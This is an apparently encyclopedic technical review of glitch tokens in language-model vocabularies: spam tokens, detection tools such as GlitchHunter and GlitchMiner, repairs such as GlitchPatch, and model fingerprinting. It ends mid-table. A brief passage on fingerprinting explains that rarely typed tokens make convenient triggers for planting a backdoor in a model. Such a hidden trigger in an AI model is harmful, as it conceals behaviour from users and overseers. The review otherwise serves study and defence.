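Spammers insert advertisements into unrelated websites so that search engines will index the ads. MIT Technology Review found a search page on a US National Institutes of Health site that listed a Chinese porn site, whose name also appears in at least five GPT-4o tokens. Much of the better Chinese writing is in apps that block crawlers, so spam makes up a larger share of the text they can collect.

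Cai and Das both thought that OpenAI had failed to clean the Chinese text before building the tokenizer. Sander Land told the magazine that developers often keep improving their filters after building the tokenizer. Spam can therefore add tokens to the vocabulary and then be largely removed from the text the model learns from.

Zhang and colleagues suspect instead that the spam was in the model's main training data, but not in the more selective data used in later stages. They looked at one news site in mC4, a public web collection, and found the name of a gambling game 67 times, concentrated at the top and bottom of the page. A model trained on many such pages should learn that one spam phrase follows another. They report that GPT models given a spam token do tend to answer with related spam, which we would not expect from a model that had never been trained on the tokens.

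Because token numbers run roughly from frequent to rare, they also used them to estimate how common the spam was. For token number $i$, the estimated frequency $F$ in the tokenizer's data is

$$F(i) \approx e^{a}\, i^{b}$$

Zhang and colleagues fitted $a$ and $b$ on public text collections. On mC4, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, compared with 2.14% by direct count. They applied the same method to token 185,946, the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, and estimated that pages related to her made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into another collection at that rate, the name became token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o. They also estimated that the name was about 2.6 times as frequent as a polite Chinese word for "hello". Token numbers depend only on the text used to build the tokenizer, so they can't show how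 much of the spam was left when OpenAI trained the model.

On LessWrong, a forum where much of the early work on glitch tokens appeared, one reader played devil's advocate and suggested that OpenAI might have kept the spam on purpose. If each spam phrase has its own token, a model can learn to skip it and still use the rest of the page, without the spam affecting the embeddings of ordinary words. This would help with pages like those from the news site in mC4. Another reader thought carelessness was more likely, and argued that if OpenAI had trained on so much spam, researchers who trick models into reciting their training data would have found it. The first reader replied that the best-known work of that kind predated GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's questions. No public evidence shows that OpenAI kept the spam deliberately, and the rest of the vocabulary doesn't look that carefully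 planned.

### Finke's analysis of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of models with the same vocabulary as GPT-4o and GPT-5. Anyone could then examine how training had affected each token. Lennart Finke did so in September, starting with the norm of each token's embedding.

About 936 tokens formed a separate group with embedding norms of around 2. Weight decay shrinks the embeddings of tokens that never occur, so Finke concluded that these tokens had probably never appeared in gpt-oss's training. Nearly all were placeholders reserved by OpenAI or single bytes, including eleven byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. The one exception was token 20,373, a five-byte sequence that seems to join a character in an older Chinese encoding to one in UTF-8. The spam tokens were not in this group.

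Some of them had very large norms instead. The English tokens with the largest norms were " accordingly" (246.7) and " code" (243.7), followed by others that are common or typical of step-by-step reasoning. Among tokens in other scripts, many of those with the largest norms were Chinese gambling and adult phrases, with norms of around 200. Others were pieces of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and Thai football terms. These embeddings were also far from the average embedding, unlike those of GPT-J's glitch tokens.

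Finke used the gpt-oss weights to find candidate glitch tokens to test on GPT-5, which uses the same vocabulary. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a word in Malayalam, a language of southern India, that apparently means "people". The meanings are close, so the model seems to have learned roughly what the token meant but not how to write it.

Finke then took the Chinese tokens with the largest norms and asked five models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. In the 49 published results, GPT-5 was right all four times on 18 tokens and never right on 19. GPT-5 mini was right all four times on only four. All five models failed on 11 of the tokens. Anthropic's Claude 4, which was not one of the five, answered every question correctly, so the phrases are not too obscure to translate.

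Finke concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 and gpt-oss on phrases from adult websites, because a model can translate a token correctly only if the token appeared in its training data. This is good evidence that some of the spam survived the filters, but not that there was much of it. Finke also looked for a source and found that tokens the models recognized tended to have more search hits on GitHub (the rank correlation was 0.448). GitHub is a code-sharing site that hosts both spam and lists of phrases to block. Finke acknowledged, however, that phrases with many hits on GitHub may simply be common everywhere.

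There is less support for Finke's view that the tokens no model recognized were probably missing from the training data. One of them, a lottery phrase, has a norm of 207.7, almost as large as that of the best-recognized phrases and a hundred times that of the placeholders. If a norm near 2 means that a token never occurred in the training data, a norm of 207.7 can't also mean that. More likely the phrase did occur, but only in lists of spam that gave no clue to its meaning.

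A reader objected that many factors affect an embedding's norm, and that only experiments changing one factor at a time could separate them. The reader added that the argument from weight decay assumes untied embeddings and a particular form of decay. Finke had no settled explanation for the large norms. One suggestion for the English tokens was that OpenAI had trained on code last, which refreshed those tokens while the rest decayed slightly. That wouldn't explain the lottery phrases. The Adam optimizer's tendency to enlarge the updates of rare tokens might explain them, but the norms alone aren't enough to tell. Finke's translation test doesn't depend on the explanation, because Finke used the norms only to pick candidates.

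Finke also listed odd replies from GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. A Japanese phrase that had been the default username on baseball message boards made GPT-4o mini invent facts about baseball, so the model had learned that the token was associated with baseball but not what it meant. The same model wrote about the word "terminate" when asked for a poem using "CHKERRQ", a name from C code. These are one person's examples, and Finke did not report how often each reply occurred.

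### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek-V3 has very little Chinese spam in its vocabulary, but it has other kinds of glitch tokens. The January 2025 post *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes about a day of testing by one person. The tester removed tokens with nonstandard characters, including all the Chinese ones, which cut the vocabulary from 128,000 entries to 70,698. The tester then asked DeepSeek-V3 twice to repeat each remaining token, with slightly different instructions each time, and read through the failures by hand, leaving out trivial ones such as added spaces.

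The simplest cases were fragments such as "CHANTABILITY", which came back as "MERCHANTABILITY", a word from software licences. OpenAI had independently ended up with the same fragment in GPT-4o, which spelled it "Chanceability" in Finke's tests.

Other tokens produced words on a related theme. "everydaycalculation" turned into the names of similar maths websites. "kasarangang", which means "moderate" in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, sometimes became "°C" or "temperature". The tester thought Cebuano Wikipedia mostly uses the word to describe climates. About a hundred of the non-English failures were like this, mainly from Philippine languages, and the tester didn't have time to examine most of them.

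A few tokens seemed to have no content. The model replaced "referentziak" with a word that suited the sentence, with the previous word or with nothing. A blank embedding should produce this behavior if attention fills it with information from the surrounding text. The model responded more strangely to " Nameeee", answering with arrows, emoji or "MR" when asked to say it. When asked "Who is John Nameeee?", it named John McCain and John the Baptist.

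R1, the version of V3 that reasons before it answers, also sometimes treated a glitch token as the marker that ends its reasoning. It then broke off, and its output became confused. The tester also found that long runs of special markers made the model stop acting as a chatbot and continue the text instead, as did pasting in the whole post, with its many glitch tokens. Endless repetition is weaker evidence of a glitch token's effect, because both models could repeat themselves endlessly without one in the prompt.

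Readers found gaps in the method. Most of the discarded tokens decode into normal text, so the tester could have included them. The test also missed some glitch tokens because the prompts put them in quotation marks. "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT", for example, is a single token, but directly after a quotation mark it splits into several ordinary ones. The list is therefore a sample and can't be used to judge whether DeepSeek has more glitch tokens than its competitors.

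### Stray characters in output

In some similar later reports, the input is ordinary and the strange text appears in the output. DeepSeek V3.1 inserted the character 极 ("extreme") into unrelated answers on several platforms, including DeepSeek's own, according to besthub.dev's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Keeps Spitting the ‘Extreme’ Token*. The character is unlikely to be an under-trained token, because its vocabulary number, 2,577, is so low that it must have been frequent in the tokenizer's data. In *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, a user named alexchenyu reported the same character in the output of a compressed copy of R1 when prompts exceeded about 50,000 tokens, and blamed the compression. Compression can't be the whole cause if DeepSeek's own service had the fault too.

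The reports from 2026 mostly come from individual users. *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (Pinheiro, 2026) collects several. In January, a developer found Chinese gambling phrases in messages and code from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. In February, another developer got Chinese and Thai gambling text mixed with malformed commands from GPT-5.2, and the text disappeared after a change of settings. OpenAI's support staff publicly acknowledged a problem in July. In October, a ChatGPT notification on Pinheiro's phone about a conversation in Portuguese contained three Chinese characters meaning roughly "lottery online".

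The text matches spam in the vocabulary, which suggests a link, but as Pinheiro says, nobody has shown that the tokens caused the text. Training gives very low scores to tokens that are never the correct next token, so a model that writes such a phrase unprompted probably learned to write it during training.

Another story from October 2026 fits the classic pattern of one word that breaks the model, but there is even less evidence for it. An X user reported getting three screens of gibberish after asking ChatGPT to translate a sentence into Serbian. The sentence contained the Russian word for a hemivertebra, a malformed bone of the spine. androidinsider.ru's *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android* (2026) tried the word and got a normal translation.

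### Guessing which model is behind a service

Companies sometimes test a new model in public under a false name, and resellers don't always deliver the model they advertise. Glitch tokens can help identify the actual model because they depend on its vocabulary. *LLMmap* (2024) suggested asking an unknown model to repeat a known glitch token, but said it was uncertain how robust the method would be.

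Users tried something like this in April 2025, when OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, announced an anonymous model, Quasar Alpha, in *“Stealth” model* (2025). The website verseaitech.netlify.app reported that the model made a Chinese translation error known from OpenAI's newer tokenizer. Kilo's *Quasar Alpha* added that the model's tool-call identifiers had OpenAI's format. The translation error alone would have shown only that the model shared a vocabulary with GPT-4o.

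A more common test counts tokens. Services usually report how many tokens a prompt used. If the tokenizer cuts text $x$ into $T(x)$ tokens and the service adds a fixed number $c$ of hidden ones, the reported count is $n(x) = T(x) + c$. Subtracting the counts for two texts removes the unknown constant:

$$n(x) - n(y) = T(x) - T(y)$$

The tester compares these differences with those from published tokenizers. In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, davedean (2026) used token counts to check a rumour that this unidentified model was GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai. davedean reasoned that developers can't easily hide a tokenizer and seldom change it. Later in 2026, developers found that the token counts of another unidentified model, Ox Alpha, differed from GLM-5.3's only by a constant, but other analysts still suspected that the model came from Xiaomi.

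The method did poorly when *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested it on held-out models. The paper fixed the thresholds on a separate set of models, where the method made no mistakes. On the held-out models, the method could assess only half of the cases, and among those it recognized only half of the related pairs. A close match is still good evidence that two models have the same tokenizer and hidden wrapping, but it is poor evidence that they are the same model, since whole families share a vocabulary and some companies borrow one from a competitor.

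Asking a model what it is is a less reliable way to identify it. In March 2026, Reuters tested Hunter Alpha, a model whose developer was undisclosed. It described itself as Chinese and gave the same training cutoff as DeepSeek's chatbot, but it turned out to be Xiaomi's. Świstak (2026), in *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?*, found a Qwen model that introduced itself as Claude, and warned that no single test is certain.

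Newer methods of identifying a model don't need glitch tokens. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) repeatedly asks for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages and compares how often each answer comes up. One service sold under a company's own brand was indistinguishable from an openly available Qwen model. But *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns that a dishonest provider can fake such signs.

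A model's owner can also use under-trained tokens to identify copies of the model. *UTF* (2024) finds these tokens with a version of Land and Bartolo's method, then trains the model to give a chosen reply to them. The owner can later send the tokens to a suspected copy and look for that reply. Ordinary users are unlikely to type these tokens by accident, which makes them convenient triggers for a planted backdoor.

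## Finding glitch tokens by behaviour and repairing them

Land and Bartolo's detector first checks the weights for signs of missing training, then tests the model. Most later studies start with the test and count any token the model can't handle as a glitch token, regardless of its training history. This approach can catch tokens that the model misreads despite plenty of training, and it can work without access to the weights. But the results depend heavily on the test, and counts for essentially the same model range from 20 tokens to more than 6,000.

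### GlitchHunter's three tests

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, give an example from the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003. The model correctly answered a question about the game studio Nitrome when it received the name as the tokens "Nit" and "rome". After the researchers deleted one space from the question, the model received the single token "TheNitrome" and wrote about curry.

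One group of researchers defines a glitch token by the harm it does to a model's answers. Measuring that harm fully would require averaging answer quality over every possible task and wording, so they used three tasks instead: repeat the string, spell it with hyphens, and give its length. For "Hello", the correct answers are "Hello", "H-e-l-l-o" and 5. Each prompt began with three solved examples. A token that failed any of the tasks counted as a glitch token.

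The tests covered seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. Their three tokenizers have 182,517 entries in total, and Li and colleagues collected 7,895 glitch tokens. Three of them then sorted these tokens into five types:

| Type | Example | Share in three OpenAI models | Share in four models with Llama's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words run together | "ByPrimaryKey" | 3–8% | 20–26% |
| Letters that form no word | "davidjl" | 6–26% | 18–27% |
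| No letters | runs of brackets and quotation marks | 36–48% | 5–13% |
| Letters mixed with other characters | "\GeneratedValue" | 17–40% | 2–5% |
| Characters outside the basic English set | "réalis" | 6–13% | 37–46% |

These types describe how a token looks and don't explain why it fails. For example, "réalis" looks like an ordinary fragment of French words such as "réalisation". Each type's share of the glitch tokens would be more informative alongside its share of the whole vocabulary, since a tokenizer with many foreign fragments will probably have many foreign glitch tokens.

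Li and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers into five kinds: misspellings, refusals, unrelated answers, repetitions of the question, and random characters. Random characters were the most common failure on the repetition task, making up between 30% of failures (in the smaller Llama 2 model) and 80% (in GPT-3.5). Some of the other failures are hardly glitches, such as the larger Llama 2 model repeating the German word "wurden" as "werden", or GPT-4 declining to repeat a slur. Li and colleagues' definition excludes refusals on safety grounds, so the slur shouldn't have counted.

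Two results from Li and colleagues suggest that many of the 7,895 glitch tokens were not rare in training. The two Llama 2 models have the same tokenizer and training data, yet they shared only 1,070 glitch tokens, about a third of their combined list. If missing training text were the main cause, the two lists should largely agree. Many of the glitch tokens are also common. On average, glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the text in three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. They include "Assuming" in text-davinci-003 and "doesn", the start of "doesn't", in Vicuna, a model derived from Llama.

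Testing a whole vocabulary took hours, so Li and colleagues looked for a shortcut. When they plotted Llama 2's embeddings, most of the glitch tokens lay close together. Their program, GlitchHunter, uses this in a loop:

1. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space.
2. The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding densely connected groups in a network, divides the tokens into many small clusters.
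3. GlitchHunter tests 5% of the tokens in each cluster and drops the clusters in which it finds no failures.
4. It repeats these steps with the remaining tokens until no more clusters drop out.

GlitchHunter took about 83 minutes on average across eight open models, compared with 365 minutes for a full test. It found 63% of the glitch tokens, and over 99% of the tokens it reported were real failures.

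Zhang and colleagues got much worse results with it, finding that it caught only 27% of the glitch tokens in five models, compared with 64% for their own GlitchProber. GlitchProber tests a tenth of the vocabulary, trains a classifier on the internal activity those tokens cause, and uses it to choose which other tokens to test. Clustering may work well only for some kinds of failure. Under-trained tokens tend to have similar embeddings because training affects them in similar ways, but there is no obvious reason why well-trained tokens that a model misspells should cluster.

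### GlitchMiner's search for uncertainty

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, reasoned that a model should be unsure what to write when it has to repeat a token it doesn't understand. They asked each model to repeat a token $t$ and supplied the start of the answer, up to the opening quotation mark, so that the next token should be $t$ itself. They then measured the entropy of the model's prediction:

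$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and highest if all tokens are equally likely. In all ten models they studied, glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal ones.

Computing the entropy for every token would take as long as testing them all, so GlitchMiner estimates it. It starts from one token $c$ with embedding $e_c$ and calculates the gradient of the entropy with respect to that embedding. The estimate for another token is then

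$$\hat H(t) = H(c) + \nabla_e H(c) \cdot (e_t - e_c)$$

This straight-line estimate is accurate only near $c$, so GlitchMiner considers just the 32 untested tokens nearest to $c$. It tests the eight with the highest estimates and moves to the one with the highest actual entropy. GlitchMiner found far fewer glitch tokens without the restriction to nearby tokens.

Wu and colleagues considered a single repetition prompt unreliable because a slight rewording can change the result, so they counted a token as a glitch token only if the model failed to repeat it in three different prompts. By that standard, the first 2,000 tokens that GlitchMiner tested in each model contained 980 glitch tokens on average. Land and Bartolo's method found 886 among its first 2,000, and GlitchHunter found 83.

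The averages combine very different results from individual models. In Qwen2.5-7B, 1,893 of the 2,000 tokens that Land and Bartolo's method ranked as most suspicious failed all three prompts, slightly more than GlitchMiner found. In Llama-2-7b-chat, only 186 did, while GlitchMiner found 532. Signs of missing training therefore predict failure very well in some models and poorly in others.

A search for high-entropy predictions can also miss tokens that the model gets wrong with confidence. When text-davinci-002 had to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", the most famous glitch token, it was 99.99% sure of a wrong token. The entropy of such a prediction can't exceed about 0.002, while the maximum for that vocabulary is 10.8, so the search would reach this token late, if at all.

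### How the definition sets the count

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a test modelled on how people learn language. In October 2026, several of the same researchers used its three tasks, repetition, spelling and length, for GlitchPatch. The model must repeat a token byte for byte, spell it with the right characters in the right order, and give its exact number of characters. If the model fails any of the three tasks, the token is a glitch token.

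By this definition, Tang and colleagues classed between 11.86% (Qwen3.8-27B) and 19.50% (Mistral-7B) of the vocabulary as glitch tokens in ten models. In 2024, Land and Bartolo typically found 0.1% to 1%. Studies of one older model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, show similar differences, so newer models don't explain the gap. One of these studies, *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026), tested each token with a single request to repeat it.

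| Study | What counts as a failure | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | probability stays below 1% in three highly repetitive prompts | 20 | 0.06% |
| Wu and colleagues | wrong in all three repetition prompts (2,000 tokens tested) | 532 | 1.7% |
| Li and colleagues | wrong in repetition, spelling or length, after solved examples | about 2,300 | 7% |
| Fan and colleagues | wrong in one repetition prompt that begins the answer | 4,743 | 15% |
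| Zhang and colleagues | wrong in one repetition prompt | 6,425 | 20% |

(Land and Bartolo tested the base model and the others its chat version. The figure for Li and colleagues follows from the number and percentage of glitch tokens that GlitchHunter found.)

The requests in the last two rows are almost the same, but Fan and colleagues supply the opening words of the answer, "Here is the repeated string:". They also don't test 229 tokens that are control markers, can't be decoded or never result from ordinary text. Even if all 229 had failed, the two counts would still differ by more than 1,400 tokens. The added words probably explain much of this difference, though the two groups may also have scored the answers differently. Solved examples seem to help even more, since Li and colleagues, who included them, found fewer failures with three tasks than the other two groups found with one.

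The GlitchQuiz counts are high partly because the instructions include no solved examples. The normal and glitch tokens also add up to the entire vocabulary, so the counts must include control markers and incomplete characters, which other studies exclude. Many tokens begin with a space, so a model may fail an exact-match test just for leaving out the space.

The number of glitch tokens also depends on the model's ability. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 22,026, while the 70-billion-parameter version, which has the same vocabulary, has 15,878. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 in the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1,020 in the third, a drop they attribute to more training data.

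Most tokens that a model can't repeat or spell in isolation do little harm in an ordinary question. Tang and colleagues checked four standard benchmarks, which test general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Across the ten models, only 1.9% of the questions contained a detected glitch token. GlitchPatch replaced tokens in 489 cases, which corrected five wrong answers, made two right answers wrong and left the other 482 results unchanged.

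Glitch tokens matter more when the task depends on the exact string. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested each token in three tasks: answering a question about something with the token in its name, copying a sentence, and completing code that used the token as a name. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. Comparing this with the failure rate for normal tokens in the same tasks would show how much of it is due to the glitch tokens.

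### Should miscounting characters qualify?

The length task is the most doubtful part of the definition, because a model can use a word correctly and still get its length wrong. A model receives tokens rather than individual letters, so it must have learned the spelling of "Infrastructure" to count its 14 letters.

Tang and colleagues recalculated their results under narrower definitions. In each model, between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens (22% on average) failed only the length task. They defend the task by pointing out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes it, so the models can generally count characters. They conclude that the failures are largely specific to particular tokens.

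That would be more convincing with a breakdown by token length. Most tokens are short, so a model that counts reliably up to six letters and then starts making mistakes would pass on most of the vocabulary. It would fail on particular tokens only because they are long. Comparing glitch and normal tokens of equal length and similar frequency could settle the matter. Until someone does that, a wrong letter count is weak evidence that a token is abnormal. Spelling tests have a milder version of the same problem.

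Even without both tasks, repetition failures alone make up 6.8% to 9.6% of the vocabularies, far more glitch tokens than Land and Bartolo found. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how strictly each study tests repetition. Land and Bartolo test whether a model can reproduce a token at all, even after nearly twenty examples, while GlitchQuiz requires it to do so correctly on the first request. The lower figure is the better estimate of how many tokens the model has barely learned, because the higher one measures how many it handles unreliably for any reason.

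### Repairs inside the model

Three of the four published repairs change what happens inside the network.

GlitchProber corrects activations, the values that a network computes while it processes a prompt. It first records which neurons are active for more than 99% of a sample of normal tokens and which are never active for that sample. When the model processes a glitch token, GlitchProber adds a fixed amount to the values of the first group and shrinks those of the second by division, which makes the pattern more normal. In Llama 2 it does this in layers 19 to 28, because changes too close to the output made the repair less effective. Zhang and colleagues reported that GlitchProber repaired an average of 50.06% of glitch tokens across five models.

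The corrections can make a model less accurate and slower. Fan and colleagues found that GlitchProber cut Yi-6B-Chat's score on a mathematics benchmark from 40.7 to 11.2, though most other models' scores barely changed. Their simple implementation also slowed Llama 2 from 66 to 12 tokens per second. Tang and colleagues measured a slowdown of only about 9%, so the loss of speed probably depends on how well the method is programmed.

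GlitchEdit repairs a glitch token by changing its embedding. It mixes the token's vector with those of up to ten normal neighbours, in steps of a tenth, and keeps a mixture only if the model's behaviour improves. This requires no training and doesn't slow the model down. However, if training never updated the token's vector, its neighbours are arbitrary, and mixing them in can't teach the model how the token is spelled. GlitchEdit should therefore work best for tokens that the model has partly learned and whose vectors are near those of related words.

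GlitchCleaner leaves the original weights alone and adds a small trainable module to some of the later layers. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB$$

Fan and colleagues set both the scaling factor $\alpha$ and the width $r$ to 4. In Llama 2, one such weight matrix is 4,096 by 11,008, or about 45 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together have about 60,000. The gate $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so other prompts go through the original model.

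They trained the module on requests to repeat each glitch token, paired with the correct answers, and reported an average repair rate of 86.88% across five models. But they built the training set from the same tokens and prompt they had used to find the failures. If they also measured the repair rate with that prompt, as their description suggests, the module may have partly memorized the answers. A different test better shows how well the repair generalizes.

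Tang and colleagues ran that test on all three methods and on GlitchPatch, with the same ten models and GlitchQuiz tasks:

| Method | What it changes | Mean fix rate | Mean preparation time | Slowdown in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | activations | 24.63% | 2.2 hours | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | embeddings | 58.39% | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | added module with a gate | 70.73% | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
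| GlitchPatch | input sequence | 85.10% | 0.9 hours | below 0.1% |

GlitchPatch did best in every model. The comparison favours it somewhat, because its developers ran the test and it chooses its repairs using questions about repetition, spelling and length, which the final test also measures. The questions were worded differently, though, and GlitchPatch also led in the tasks with names, sentences and code, where it raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, compared with 57.9% for GlitchCleaner. The repairs also made unsafe replies less common.

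### GlitchPatch and the trouble with "Infrastructure"

Companies often don't want to alter a model they have tested and deployed. Tang and colleagues therefore left the weights unchanged and changed how the text reaches the model. If a single token causes trouble, the model may handle the same characters better when they are split into several tokens.

Deleting the merge rule that creates the glitch token would produce those pieces, but it would also break some normal tokens that are built from the glitch token. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token and "Infrastructure" is a normal one built from it. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then fails the tests on a word it used to handle.

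When Tang and colleagues deleted the rules for all the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, they fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones. Normal tokens are much more numerous, so this fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300, raising the share of glitch tokens from 17.17% to 18.91%. Splitting the tokens further by also deleting the rules for the next level of pieces lowered the fix rate in Llama and raised it in Qwen, but broke more normal tokens in both.

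GlitchPatch avoids the damage by leaving the tokenizer unchanged, so the tokenizer still encodes "Infrastructure" as one token. GlitchPatch replaces the token "rastructure" only when it appears in the tokenizer's output, using a stored series of other tokens that stand for the same bytes. It never changes normal tokens, so the reported figure of zero broken normal tokens follows from the design.

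The hard part is choosing the replacement. GlitchPatch treats the positions between the glitch token's bytes as points on a line, and links two points wherever a normal token covers exactly the bytes between them. Every route from start to end is a sequence of normal tokens that could replace the glitch token. The routes can use any normal token in the vocabulary. Restricting them to the pieces from which the tokenizer built the glitch token lowered the fix rate in Qwen3.8-27B from 87.50% to 73.82%.

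A long token can have more than 50 routes, so GlitchPatch first ranks them with a cheap score. For a route $p$ made of tokens $v_1$ to $v_k$, the score is

$$J(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} f(v_j) + 0.5\sum_{j=2}^{k} f(v_{j-1},v_j) + 0.02\,(k-1)$$

Here $f$ is the share of three short test questions that the model fails on a single token or on a pair of adjacent tokens. The last term is a small penalty for length. The pairs matter because two tokens can each work alone but fail side by side. Without that term, the fix rate in Qwen3.8-27B was 81.73%.

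The eight routes with the lowest scores go on to a fuller test. A route must first pass one question each on repetition, spelling and length. The model then answers twelve more questions, such as spelling the string backwards or picking it out of a list, and GlitchPatch calculates

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{k-1}{8}$$

where $m_+$ is the number of questions that the model answered correctly with the original token, $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of wrong answers that the replacement corrects, and $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number of correct answers that it spoils.

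Suppose the model got six of twelve questions right with the original token. A three-piece replacement that corrects five of the other six and causes no new errors scores $5/12 - 0.005 = 0.412$. If it also causes one new error, the score drops to 0.078, because the formula penalizes new errors heavily. GlitchPatch takes the route with the highest score above 0.05 and stores it if the model then answers four more questions correctly. Otherwise it leaves the glitch token unchanged.

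This selection repairs many more glitch tokens than applying one splitting rule to all of them. In three models, splitting every glitch token into the two pieces from its last merge fixed 38% to 44% of them. Splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed 48% to 54%, even without a limit on length. GlitchPatch fixed 85% to 89% in the same models. However, the stored replacements work for only one model, and developers have to repeat the search whenever they change its weights or tokenizer.

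### What a successful repair shows about the cause

A repair in the later layers doesn't reveal where a failure began. GlitchCleaner's module, for example, learns to produce the right answer and could compensate for a fault anywhere earlier in the network.

GlitchPatch comes closer to a controlled experiment, because it changes only how the text is divided into tokens and leaves the text and the weights the same. If the model can then repeat the string, it was already capable of the task, and the fault lies in how it represents the original token. That fault could be in the embedding or in how the layers process it. The repair doesn't reveal how the fault arose. The token may have been missing from the training text, as the weight indicators suggest for some tokens, or it may have appeared only in odd contexts.

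This inference is strongest for repetition, where GlitchPatch fixed 82% of the failures on average. It is weaker for length, because splitting any long word into shorter pieces probably makes its letters easier to count. In Llama 3.1 8B, at least 90% of the tokens that failed only the length task passed it after the repair, but this doesn't show that the whole tokens were defective.

The best evidence comes from the text after the glitch token. Tang and colleagues had another model write short passages that each contained a glitch token, then measured how well the original model predicted the next 32 tokens. Those 32 tokens were the same with and without the repair, and the task involved no repetition, spelling or counting. The repair reduced prediction error by 3.8% on average, and by 4.4% for the glitch tokens that GlitchPatch had fixed. The model evidently got less information from the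 single token than from its pieces.

Splitting a string differently can also make things worse, as it did for about 10,300 normal tokens in Llama. GlitchPatch tries up to eight splits and keeps the best, so some tokens may pass by luck, although the separate rounds of questions should catch most of these. Running the same search on normal tokens that had failed a test after being split would help show whether a token is bad or the model is just sensitive to tokenization. The modest results of the fixed splits also suggest that this sensitivity plays a part. If a bad embedding were the whole problem, replacing the token with single letters should nearly always work, but it failed about half the time.

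GlitchPatch couldn't repair 3,681 of the 29,451 glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B. Of these, 1,473 are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens can replace, so the method can't test whether their representation is at fault. Among glitch tokens that can be replaced, the fix rate rose with the number of possible replacements, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three to 98.7% for those with more than 50.

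For the other 2,208, the model could have received the same characters in at least one other form. For about three-quarters of them, no replacement scored above the threshold of 0.05. This is partly because the threshold was cautious. Lowering it to zero fixed about 800 more tokens but made behaviour less stable. That left about 1,400, or 5% of the glitch tokens, unfixed. Some may need a division that the search didn't try, but doubling the number of candidates to 16 raised the fix rate by less than half a percentage point. For most of these tokens, the fault probably isn't confined to the token, and the model may be unable to spell, count or copy the string in any form.

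## Ordinary tokens in rare arrangements: from byte fragments to Claude Opus 5

GlitchPatch's pair scores guard against tokens that fail only when placed side by side. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced such failures using only tokens from the better-trained half of each vocabulary. A search for under-trained tokens would have missed these inputs.

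### Tokens that break off inside a character

UTF-8 uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for most Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. The first byte of a longer character indicates how many more bytes belong to it. Byte-pair encoding ignores the boundaries between characters when it works on bytes, so it can create a token with only the first two bytes of a character, or one with the last byte of a character followed by a complete character. Jang and colleagues call these incomplete tokens and report that they make up about 1% of each of the five vocabularies in the study.

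For example, one token consists of the hexadecimal bytes E0 and A4, which can begin any of 64 characters in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Another consists of the stray byte 9F and the Chinese character 能. Together they spell "ट能", because the bytes E0, A4 and 9F encode the letter ट. When Jang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 what this string meant, its answer was about an unreadable character followed by the Korean syllable 능. That syllable is the Korean reading of 能, so the model had apparently learned something about the second token but couldn't recover the letter split between the two.

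Jang and colleagues suspect that incomplete tokens depend too heavily on adjacent tokens. An incomplete token can only appear next to a token that supplies the missing bytes, so it occurs in a narrow range of contexts. The characters it could belong to may have little in common, so the adjacent token determines the meaning.

To test this, they sorted the incomplete tokens by how many bytes were missing or left over, and paired those that fit together. They kept only canonical pairs, which a user can produce just by typing. They then chose pairs that mix two scripts, such as Devanagari and Chinese, because these are unlikely to appear in training text.

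They used Land and Bartolo's indicators to exclude the less-trained half of each vocabulary, then built up to 100 pairs per model. For comparison, they replaced each incomplete token with a complete one of nearly the same rank. They used four prompts to test whether the model could reproduce each string. In one they asked it to repeat the string exactly, in two they asked what the string meant, and in one they asked for the output of a short Python program that had the string in a list. They counted a string as a failure only if the model got it wrong in all four.

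| Model | Failures, incomplete tokens | Failures, complete tokens | Failures, same text split at character boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
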